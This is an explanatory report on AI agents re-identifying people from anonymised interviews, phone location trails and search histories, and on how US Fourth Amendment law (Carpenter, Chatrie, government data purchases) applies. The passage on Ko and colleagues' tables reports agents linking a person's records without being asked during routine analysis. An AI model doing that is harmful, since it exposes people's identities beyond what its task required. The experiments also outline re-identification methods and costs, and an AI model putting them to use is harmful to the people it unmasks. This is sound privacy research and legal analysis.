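Standard redaction software looks for names, places, dates and similar items. When Li and colleagues ran it on the 53 vulnerable interviews, agents still identified 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. The researchers then used a language model to find and rewrite the details that made each person recognisable. This cut the number to between 0 and 7 and preserved about three quarters of the information a researcher might want. Publishers can take this precaution before releasing interviews, but it doesn't protect people whose text is already online.

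To measure error properly, Wen and Li needed to know who each interview was about. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had linked to pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview for each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li then tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five correctly named 47% to 48% of the people, averaging between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview.

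The models also labelled their answers by confidence. For the six strongest setups with web search, 89% to 97% of the names labelled high or very high confidence were right, so a user could discard most of the wrong answers without checking any.

Without web search, three models that anyone can download and run still named 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. But these people were unusually visible, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 chief executives or founders, and Wen and Li warn against reading the results as a rate for the general population. Even within this group, the average setup identified with high confidence 51% of professors, whose publications set them apart, but 6% of actors, many of whom share the same film credits.

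### Phone location trails

The experiment closest to the broker market used location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland who gave their home and work addresses. For each volunteer, the researchers generated three weeks of artificial phone signals around those addresses and added invented leisure stops as a distraction. They examined a real broker's dataset to make the signals realistic.

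The agents inferred from the time of day which places were home and work, and found the addresses. They then searched public directories and websites for people who lived at one and worked at the other. If the evidence was weak at any stage, the system stopped without giving a name. It named 19 people and got 18 right, which is 42% of the volunteers. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, with no human involved.

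In a comparable 2007 study, John Krumm collected two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers, looked up their homes in an online phone directory, and named about 5% of them. The whole difference between the two studies can't be credited to AI, because they used different data in different countries and online records have improved since 2007.

The Swiss study's result could be too high or too low for the American market. About half the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where an address points to one family. The agents also used a Swiss register of the number of dwellings in each building, and not every country has such a register. Real trails may contain more errors than the artificial ones, but they also include visits to clubs, churches and clinics, which would give an agent more to check against. The researchers did not time a human analyst on the same task.

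Correctly matching a person to a location trail attaches their name to every other point in the trail, past and future. For the nurse, that would include each clinic, meeting and friend's house that her phone had recorded.

### Starting from a name

Agents can also start with a named person and collect what is known about them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent received each person's name and main employer, searched the web, and used what it found to decide what to search for next. The most accurate version collected about 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were right. Human experts collected about 15 per person, all of them right.

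That version took about 21 minutes per person, slightly longer than the experts. A faster one collected 70 facts in about five minutes. The researchers estimated the cost at under $3 a person. Most of the gain was in volume, and accuracy was lower. With 7% of 96 facts wrong, each profile contained about seven false statements. Chen and colleagues chose academics because academics leave so many public records, and describe this as a worst case for privacy.

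### Links that nobody asked for

AI agents can also identify people by accident while analyzing data. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables, one with customers' identities and one without. Each table had ten rows, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers asked agents ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Nobody had asked the agents to identify anyone, but those running Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and those running GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

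The tables were artificial and tiny, and real datasets may contain several people with similar records. Still, the result is a problem for internal rules that depend on noticing when an analyst searches for a person, as some of the optional safeguards in ODNI's policy do. An analyst might ask a general question without typing a name and still receive an answer that identifies someone. Telling the agents to protect privacy sharply reduced the linking, which is relevant to what developers should require of their models.

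### Searching everyone for a few people

In the experiments so far, the task is to identify the person a particular record belongs to. An agency might instead search the whole population's records for a small group of people. Scott (2026), who directs surveillance oversight at EPIC, writes in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that the US government wants to use AI to analyse information about Americans that it has bought from brokers.

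Suppose an agency is looking for 10,000 money launderers among 270 million adults. Its screening system is 99% sensitive, meaning that it flags 99% of the launderers, and 99% specific, meaning that it clears 99% of everyone else. The results are:

- People flagged correctly: 99% of 10,000, or 9,900.
- People flagged wrongly: 1% of 269,990,000, or about 2.7 million.
- Chance that a flagged person is a launderer: 9,900 out of about 2.71 million, or about 0.4%.

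The system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a hundred, but there are so many innocent people that they make up nearly everyone it flags. For half the flagged people to be launderers, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 27,000.

Agents could make a second check affordable. At the $2.24 that Thees and colleagues spent per person, investigating everyone on the list would cost about $6 million. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 9,800 launderers and 27,000 innocent people would still be flagged, so 27% of those flagged would be launderers. But if both checks rely on the same mistaken record, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second will help much less.

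Re-identification has a similar problem when most of the people in a dataset cannot be found. Lermen and colleagues write the share of matches that are right as

π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the fraction of people who have a true match among the candidates. TPR is the rate at which the system matches those people correctly, and FMR is the rate at which it matches them to someone else. FPIR is the rate at which it gives a match for people who have none. As π falls, the last term dominates. Using measured error rates, the researchers calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a very cautious setting would correctly match about 9% of the people who had one, and 90% of the matches it gave would be right. The system limits errors by giving no answer in nearly every case.

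That result does not carry over to the search for money launderers. A proposed identity can be checked against other facts, such as where the person works, but public records usually don't show whether someone is laundering money, so neither the agency nor its software can easily tell which flags are wrong.

### What agents change and what they leave alone

The clearest change is in cost, which Justice Alito described in *Jones* as a practical barrier to surveillance. If the price that Thees and colleagues paid held at scale, trying to identify the people behind a million phone trails would cost about $2.2 million. A thousand copies of the system running at once would finish in about 12 days. These estimates may be optimistic, because public directories limit automated access and a test on 43 people was too small to reach those limits.

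Models are also improving at the task. On 143 interviews that at least one setup had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, named 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest setting. Terra is also a larger class of model, so its later release does not explain the whole difference.

Agents can draw conclusions that no record contains. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". The writer does not name a city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne. A 2024 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, cited by Thees and colleagues, found that language models could infer details such as a writer's location, income and sex from short pieces of text with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

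Users can also ask an agent vaguer questions than a conventional database query allows, since a query has to name the fields to search. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006, and asked who the users were. The researchers had chosen these histories from about 1.6 million because each repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent had no list of candidates and no fixed set of clues. It worked out a rough profile from each history, looked for people who fitted it, and produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm. The experiment shows that such searches can succeed, but gives little indication of how often they would succeed on histories chosen at random.

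An agent can combine the nurse's location trail with a property deed only because a weather app recorded the trail and a county office published the deed. Whether she agreed to the recording or the publication, and what she was told, does not depend on who or what later combines the records.

Agents are still limited by the data available to them. In Wen and Li's experiment, agents were right 91% of the time once the person's name had appeared in their search results, but even the best setup found the name for only 53% of people. Thees and colleagues could not identify 16 of their 43 volunteers by hand from public sources, and the agents named only one of those 16, incorrectly. Keeping a record off the market or the web therefore hinders agents too, although it cannot remove what a model has already learned in training.

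Agents also do not make the underlying data accurate. In the Swiss study, one volunteer's trail led to the wrong house number and so to the wrong household. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the 143 interviews with false ones, the average share of people identified fell from 75% to 34%. Several models, however, treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. Those candidates were right, but the same reasoning would also lead a model to keep a wrong one.

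Some of the errors affect people who were never in the data. Wen and Li examined cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the agent chose another answer. In 82% of them, it named a specific other person. A landlord, employer or agency that relied on that answer would attribute the words to someone who didn't write them.

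## How far did Carpenter and Chatrie limit the third-party doctrine?

An AI agent can identify the person behind a location trail only if someone supplies the trail, and police usually get such records by ordering a company to hand them over. Since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June 2026, police generally need a warrant to make a company disclose where someone's phone has been, even for an hour or two. Bank records and dialled numbers still have no Fourth Amendment protection under *Miller* and *Smith*. Lawyers disagree about whether many other records are protected, including search histories and online purchases.

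### Carpenter and the cell towers

When a phone connects to a cell tower, the carrier records the time and the tower. Carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies sought the records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, using court orders that required less evidence than a warrant. One carrier turned over 127 days of records, and the order to another covered seven days. The records located Carpenter's phone an average of 101 times a day, each time to an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

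In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the police had conducted a search. Chief Justice John Roberts built on *Jones*, in which five justices had agreed that long-term GPS tracking of a car invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. He wrote that a phone reveals more than a car because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police also have to choose whom to follow before they use a GPS tracker, whereas tower records let them look back at the past movements of anyone who carries a phone.

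Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine to tower records. They reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and phone users do not share them in any ordinary sense, because a phone is indispensable to modern life and leaves a trail of locations whenever it is in use. Brennan, Marshall and Stewart had made similar points about banks and telephones in their 1970s dissents, but Roberts accepted them only for tower records.

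Chief Justice Roberts called the *Carpenter* decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and let police obtain tower records without a warrant in an emergency. The Court held that police needed a warrant for seven days of records, but a footnote left open whether they could obtain a shorter period without one. Roberts also declined to rule on tower dumps, in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to a particular tower during a set period.

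### A robbery and three lists

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. When she said she could not get that much, he drew a gun, made the manager open a safe, and left on foot with $195,000. Cameras and witnesses showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could find out nothing more.

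On 14 June the police asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. They directed it to Google because of Location History, an optional service that more than 500 million people had switched on. The service used GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell towers to record a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. It kept recording when no Google app was open, and even after the user deleted the app they had used to switch it on.

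The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. The warrant then set out three steps:

1. Google listed the phones inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., without names. There were 19 users.
2. The police picked nine of them. Google supplied those users' movements between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

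One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately afterwards.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found the warrant unconstitutional but let the evidence in because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that there had been no search, since the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had exposed it voluntarily. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed the trial court's decision in a single sentence. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, but not whether good faith excused them.

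### Why five justices found a search

On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

Kagan first considered how precise Location History was. It recorded about 720 positions a day, seven times as many as Carpenter's tower records, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. It also let police start from a place, because the service had in effect been monitoring any crime scene, protest or private home that later interested them.

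Kagan then argued that Location History records were more the user's own than cell-tower records are. Most people do not know that tower records exist. Location History users could edit theirs, and consulted them to recall a restaurant or their last visit to a friend's home. She compared the records to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as theirs even though Google stores them. In *Miller*, by contrast, Powell had relied on the bank's ownership of the records.

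The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a great deal. The Court had also never held that whether police conduct is a search depends on how much officers learn. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has searched the house, and the Court found a search in *Katz*, where the FBI recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. The police could use hindsight to choose their two hours from a complete record, so the short window hardly limited their power.

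The government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so what they find cannot determine whether they searched. The government's concession did much to weaken its case. Kagan also asked how any time limit would work. If it were six hours, could an officer request data for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? The majority set no minimum duration, settling the question *Carpenter* had left open.

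Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who specialises in the Fourth Amendment, supported the government. But in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) urged the Court not to rely on the short duration, or on the missing names at the early steps, in deciding whether there was a search. The majority did not treat the missing names as a reason to find no search. That was sensible, because the agents in the experiment by Thees and colleagues correctly named 18 of 43 people from trails without names, although those trails covered three weeks.

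Kerr's main argument against Chatrie was that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. The government made the same argument and added that only about a third of Google account holders had done so. Kagan doubted the figure, which appeared to include accounts in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal. She also said that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the setting on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without telling them how often or how precisely it would record their location.

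She answered more broadly that nearly everything on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photograph, requires the user to opt in to something. If opting in ended protection, *Carpenter* would cover only people who carried their phones without using them. She wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

That sentence covers much more than location, but the formal holding is only that police conduct a search when they access a person's historical phone location records. Kagan also wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" such records, which gives the government room to argue that buying them is different.

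### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable-expectation test. In his view, it has no basis in the Fourth Amendment's text, and nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect. He would instead ask whether the government searched the person's own "papers" or "effects". He thought historical evidence suggested that "effects" meant almost any personal property.

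Gorsuch concluded that Chatrie's Location History was his property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, and Google let him review, edit, export and delete it and promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Virginia's computer crime statute also defines computer data as property. Google could use the records for certain purposes, but Gorsuch compared this to handing car keys to a valet, which does not give the valet the car. In his view, the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through the data, and again when officers examined the results.

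This theory could protect a record that is not intimate, as long as it belonged to the person. It is weak because ownership depends on contracts and state law, which a company or legislature can change. Customers usually cannot delete a bank's ledger or a shop's sales records, so they have a weaker claim to own them. Gorsuch attacked the third-party doctrine as a whole but did not say how he would decide a case about bank records.

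Justice Alito rejected the property theory even for Location History. Google had sent the police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files, and Alito wrote that nobody owns historical facts about his own movements. He argued that even if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union.

### The dissents

Alito would have applied *Miller* because Google, like Miller's bank, used its customers' records in its own business, to target advertisements, and told users that it might share them with law enforcement. He thought *Carpenter* was wrongly decided, but argued that Chatrie should lose even under it because the police obtained two hours of data rather than months, the circle centred on a business open to the public, and phones work without Location History.

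Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the dissent. In her own brief opinion, she wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google. So at least six justices now accept *Carpenter*, though Barrett disagrees with the majority about how far it extends.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case. Alito thought the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure, because Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. But police have also sent geofence warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, and Kagan's reasoning about phone location does not depend on how Google used to store it.

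### Which records the doctrine still covers

The table shows the position when the government orders a company to hand over a customer's records.

| Record | Fourth Amendment position |
|---|---|
| Phone location history | Protected for any length of time (*Carpenter*, *Chatrie*) |
| Cheques, deposit slips and bank statements | Not protected (*Miller*) |
| Numbers dialled from a phone | Not protected (*Smith*) |
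| Emails, photographs and calendars stored online | Kagan treated them as private, but the Court has not decided a case about them |
| Search histories | Disputed |
| Online purchases and payment-app records | Disputed; Alito considers them unprotected under the existing doctrine |

Statutes may still give some protection to records that the Constitution does not protect. Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, two years after *Miller*. It generally requires federal agencies to use formal process to get a customer's bank records and to notify the customer. Congress can amend or repeal such a law, and this one does not bind state police.

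Alito argued that it makes little sense to treat location data differently from bank records, because people now need payment cards much as they need phones, and card records can show who has visited a psychiatrist or donated to a church. He asked whether police would need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and how the rule would treat location data from Apple Pay. He also noted that one company may supply a person's phone service, maps, payments and shopping. No other justice joined that part of his dissent, but the majority did not answer his questions.

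The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a litigation lawyer at Robinson+Cole. *Chatrie*, decided later, supports the opposite result, because searching is one of the most ordinary uses of a phone and users can review and delete the history that Google keeps. The best argument for *Kurtz* is that a person who types a question into Google wants Google to read it, whereas Chatrie did not need anyone at Google to know where he was.

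The argument for protecting purchase records is weaker. A shop is a party to the sale, as Miller's bank was to his transactions, and needs the record to deliver the goods and handle returns. However, years of purchases can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion, and people make many of them on their phones. A court that read Kagan's sentence about ordinary phone use literally would need a reason to exclude those phone purchases.

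### Is the doctrine dying?

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, thinks the Court is shrinking the doctrine until it rarely applies. In a post on TeachPrivacy (2026), he drew three limits from *Chatrie*. The doctrine might not apply if the data amounts to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life. It probably does not apply if sharing the data is an indispensable part of daily life, or if the person regards the data as their own. He argued that together these limits would put much of the data that companies hold outside the doctrine. In November, Solove's *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026) called *Chatrie* the century's most important Fourth Amendment case.

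Solove also pointed out that banks and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s. If indispensability is enough to defeat the doctrine, *Miller* and *Smith* were wrong from the start. The majority did not say so, but described the records in those cases as "limited types of personal information" and declined to extend either decision.

Other lawyers read the decision more narrowly. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats it as extending *Carpenter* to more precise location data and leaving other important questions to lower courts. John Wrench of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, takes a position between the broad and narrow readings. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), he argues that older privacy precedents now extend to new settings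 only if their reasoning fits those settings. A judge who accepted this would not assume that *Miller* covers purchase histories merely because a company holds them.

Wrench's account explains the two decisions best, because in both the Court asked whether the reasons behind *Miller* and *Smith* applied to the new records. Solove may well be right about where this leads, but lower courts cannot abandon the doctrine themselves, because the Supreme Court requires them to follow a precedent that directly controls a case even if later decisions have undermined its reasoning. Lower court judges must still apply *Miller* to ordinary bank records, but they have more freedom with kinds of records that the Court has never considered.

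### Lower courts since June

The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court vacated two other geofence rulings, from the Eleventh Circuit and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, and told those courts to reconsider, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). Whether a search took place is now largely settled in such cases, and the remaining dispute is about which warrants can authorise one.

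On 5 August Judge Carlton Reeves, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, ruled on tower dumps, a question *Carpenter* had left open. A magistrate had refused four warrants to FBI agents investigating violent crimes around Jackson. Reeves upheld the refusal and, according to Court Watch, cited *Chatrie* thirteen times. He held that tower dumps are unconstitutional even with a warrant, because they collect the records of many people who just happened to be nearby.

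Reeves's ruling goes further than *Chatrie*, which did not decide whether any geofence warrant was valid. The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Mississippi, held in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional, and the magistrate had relied on that decision. A federal court in Nevada had also rejected tower dumps in 2025 (Cushing, 2026, *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional*). Courts outside the Fifth Circuit need not agree with Reeves, and the Justice Department could appeal.

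In Chatrie's case, the Supreme Court told the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each of the three steps met the requirements for a warrant. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, wrote that at least the second and third steps failed. The warrant did not specify how officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". They had asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed three people's trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Kerr had defended the first step as narrow enough in time and area, but considered the second unclear.

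In September a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In October the court scheduled the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

How well a warrant protects people depends on the judge who reviews it. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. If the Fourth Circuit accepts the wording in Chatrie's warrant, officers could keep choosing whose movements to examine more closely. Chatrie may gain nothing even if the court rejects the wording, because a majority of its judges had already concluded that the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

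## Does the government need a warrant for data it buys?

No court appears to have decided whether the government needs a warrant for data it buys. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, companies handed over records because a court order or a warrant required them to. A broker sells records to an agency by choice, and agencies that buy without a warrant rely on that difference. Resch, writing after *Chatrie*, found no ruling that squarely settles whether the difference matters.

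A judge would have to decide whether an agency conducts a search when it buys someone's location history. If it does, the agency could still win if the judge finds that the seller's agreement counts as consent, since officers can search without a warrant when a person with authority over the place or thing consents.

### Kerr's argument from consent

The most developed defence of purchases dates from 2021. Kerr, in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, accepts that people have Fourth Amendment rights in some company records and argues that agencies can buy those records anyway. His reasoning has five steps:

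1. A person who sells something to the police gives up any Fourth Amendment rights in it. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective browsed in an adult bookshop, bought two magazines with a marked $50 note, and then arrested the clerk for distributing obscene material. The Supreme Court held that he had not searched the shop, because it was open to the public, and had not seized the magazines, because the clerk had chosen to sell them. Kerr calls this the willing seller rule.
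2. Before *Carpenter*, a company was the only party with rights in its business records, so it could sell them to anyone. Since *Carpenter*, customers have rights in some of those records too.
3. When several people have rights in the same property, one of them can usually let the police search it. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), a woman let officers search a bedroom she shared with a bank robbery suspect. The Court reasoned that people who share access to or control of property accept the risk that one of them will allow a search.
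4. A company has at least joint control of the records it creates, stores and uses. Its customers may not even know that the records exist.
5. The company can therefore consent to a search of the records, and a voluntary sale is a form of consent.

The money matters little in this argument. Kerr thinks a company can sell the records just as lawfully as it can give them away.

Kerr acknowledged that no court had ruled on the point, and relied on cases about employers. In *Walker v. Coffey* (2018), state prosecutors wanted a Pennsylvania State University employee's work emails. The university asked for legal papers, accepted a subpoena that turned out to be invalid, and handed over the emails. A federal appeals court held that the university controlled the email system and could consent to the search on its own. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), another appeals court held that an employer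 could consent to a search of an employee's office computer, even though the employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his office.

Kerr also thinks it doesn't matter how many times the data has changed hands, because each buyer needs full control of a database to use it and can therefore consent to a search of it. On this view, an aggregator that had never heard of the nurse's weather app could consent to a search of her location trail.

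His argument covers only records that a company creates about its customers. He leaves open whether a company could also consent to a search of their emails and other content. A landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's flat, nor a hotel clerk to a search of a guest's room, and a company that stores someone's messages may be in the same position.

### Private searches and state action

Kerr could instead have argued that the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private parties. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Court held that a federal agent who then looked inside did not conduct a new search, because he learned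 nothing the employees hadn't already seen.

Aaron Sobel takes this argument further. In his Yale Law & Policy Review article *End-Running Warrants*, and later on the law and national security website Lawfare, he argues that a government purchase is not "state action", meaning conduct that the Constitution restricts. If he is right, a person could have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data and still have no Fourth Amendment claim.

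*Carpenter* makes this hard to accept. The phone company collected the tower records for its own purposes, yet the Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained them. Sobel could answer that the court order in that case was an act of government. But an agency's purchase of data and an analyst's query on it are also acts of government.

*Jacobsen* also allows less than it seems to. It lets officials look at what a private party has already examined, but probably nobody at a broker has ever examined the nurse's trail. An analyst who picks it out of billions of signals learns something that no employee of the broker knew.

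Some sellers also work so closely with the police that a court might treat them as part of the government. Missouri's highway patrol, for example, tracked a phone with help from an employee of Fog Data Science, which sells a location service to police departments. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie* that the Constitution covers searches that officials enlist private parties to carry out. Kerr set aside whether sellers are state actors because the answer might vary by seller and the consent argument does not depend on it.

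### The government's own theories

Agencies have explained their legal position mostly in letters, short memos and comments to reporters. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not believe it needed a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials concluded that *Carpenter* did not protect data from apps because users had disclosed it voluntarily. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration doubted this conclusion in a letter to two senators in February 2021. According to *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024), some federal agencies declined to use Locate X, a phone-tracking product from Babel Street, after their lawyers questioned whether it was legal.

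ICE has made a narrower claim, that the Fourth Amendment is not a concern when the data carries advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) call this claim spurious in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*. A trail without a name can still identify a person, as the Swiss experiment showed, and the majority in *Chatrie* found a search even though the data lacked names.

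Some argue that officials can buy the data without a warrant because anyone can buy it, but Tokson replies that ordinary people cannot. Venntel and Babel Street sell their tracking services to government agencies. A Venntel licence costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and even Fog's cheaper service starts at $7,500. Advertisers buy data in large blocks without names.

Tokson argues that location trails would not lose protection just because the public could buy them. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to detect lamps for growing marijuana. Anyone could buy or rent such a camera, but the Supreme Court held that this was a search because the cameras were not in "general public use". In *Bond v. United States* (2000), an officer squeezed a bag in a bus's luggage rack. Other passengers might have handled the bag, but the Court held that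 this was a search because passengers don't expect people to feel their bags in that way.

Tokson somewhat understates how much private buyers can do. He mentions a Catholic group that spent millions on dating-app data to identify gay priests, but treats it as an exception. The FTC alleged that a Mobilewalla client used location data to target nurses, which suggests that businesses can also reach particular groups. Tokson's argument still holds for location trails, since few households buy them. It barely applies to people-search reports, which anyone can order for a few dollars, and it would weaken for location data if AI agents made such purchases routine.

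The government's other main argument is that users agreed to share their data. App permissions are poor evidence of this. Tokson points out that permission requests typically do not mention selling data, that reading every applicable privacy policy would take hundreds of hours a year, and that refusing permission often makes an app useless. The nurse let her weather app read her location so she could get a local forecast. In *Chatrie*, Justice Kagan relied on similar facts about Google's prompts, which did not explain how the company might pass location data to the government.

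A more explicit notice might be harder to dismiss. ZwillGen points out that *Chatrie* leaves open what consent a company needs before it can make money from location data. But Kagan rejected the idea that people lose protection whenever they switch on a phone feature, and a sentence about government buyers in an app's terms would probably not persuade most judges that they do.

### Can a company give up its customers' rights?

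These replies do not defeat Kerr's argument, which is based on the company's control of the records. It does not require that the data be publicly available or that the user agreed to anything. Kerr has even argued elsewhere that terms of service have no effect on Fourth Amendment rights. To refute his argument, his critics have to show that a company has no authority to consent to a search of its customers' records.

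Tokson argues that the comparison with shared homes fails. Flatmates each have a personal stake in the rooms they share, but an app company has no such stake in its customer's location records, which concern her alone and may reveal her religion, friends or relationships. Kerr could answer that authority to consent comes from control, and that Penn State also had no personal stake in its employee's emails. But the appeals court in that case found that the employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy against her employer, and people who download a weather app have not accepted an employer's control over their correspondence.

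Resch quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, comparing the purchases to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. Legally, a landlord cannot consent to a police search of a tenant's flat, but he can show the police his own rent ledger. The comparison therefore depends on whether a location trail is more like the flat or the ledger.

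*Chatrie* suggests that Google, at least, could not consent to a government search of its users' Location History. Kagan likened those records to emails and photographs, and Kerr doubted that a company could consent to a search of that kind of content. If Google still held Location History and tried to sell it to the government, Kerr would have trouble defending the sale under his own argument.

Broker data is a harder case. The nurse cannot open, correct or delete the trail that a broker holds, and she probably doesn't know it exists. That makes it like the phone company's tower records, which Kerr considers the clearest example of records a company can sell. It would be strange if people had less protection because a company told them less, so a judge could reasonably reject the consent argument. Gorsuch's property theory would not easily solve the problem, because it depended on the control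 that Google's terms gave users.

Tokson's other main objection is that the government cannot avoid a constitutional rule by paying someone else to break it. Suppose Venntel sold government agents heat scans of people's homes, searchable by address. Under *Kyllo*, the agents would need a warrant to make such a scan themselves, and Tokson thinks they should also need one to buy it. The Supreme Court warned in 1927 against violating the Constitution by "circuitous and indirect methods".

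Kerr replies that every warrant rule has exceptions. Police often search houses without a warrant because a resident consents, and nobody concludes that houses have lost their protection. This is a good answer to the claim that every purchase is an evasion. It is weaker for the heat scans, because Venntel would have had no more right than the police to see inside the homes. Location data falls between a flatmate's consent and the heat scans, because the app had permission to collect it but the user gave that permission for another purpose.

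### What the *Chatrie* opinion supports

Kagan's opinion contains wording that supports either answer. Near the start, she wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which does not describe a purchase. ZwillGen likewise describes the holding as a rule about compelling companies to produce data. But she later wrote that police conduct a search "when they acquire that information", and her final statement of the holding uses the word "accesses". Both of those words also describe what a buyer does. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, says the decision protects location records generated by any third-party app, though it refers to police getting them from a provider.

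Critics of data purchases rely most on a sentence near the end of the Supreme Court's discussion of the third-party doctrine. Kagan wrote that people who merely use their phones in ordinary ways do not give companies private information "which then can be freely passed on to the government". Laperruque and Ringrose argue that, given this, it makes little sense for the need for a warrant to depend entirely on whether the government paid for the data.

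The words between the dashes mean that if users really had shared the information, the third-party doctrine would let the company pass it on freely. Kagan denied that users had shared it, so the natural conclusion is that the company cannot do so. "Freely passed on" also fits a voluntary transfer better than a response to a warrant. But the case did not involve a voluntary transfer, so a lower court could fairly treat the phrase as a description of the old doctrine, not a ruling on sales.

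A less noticed part of the reasoning in *Chatrie* may weaken Kerr's argument more. *Matlock* rests on the idea that people who share property accept a risk. The government similarly claimed in *Chatrie* that Google's users had "assumed the risk" of sharing their movements, and the majority rejected that claim. If people do not accept that risk by switching on a location service, it is hard to see why they should be taken to accept that the company will consent to a police search. Kerr's best reply is that *Matlock* concerns who controls property, whatever the other person knew or intended.

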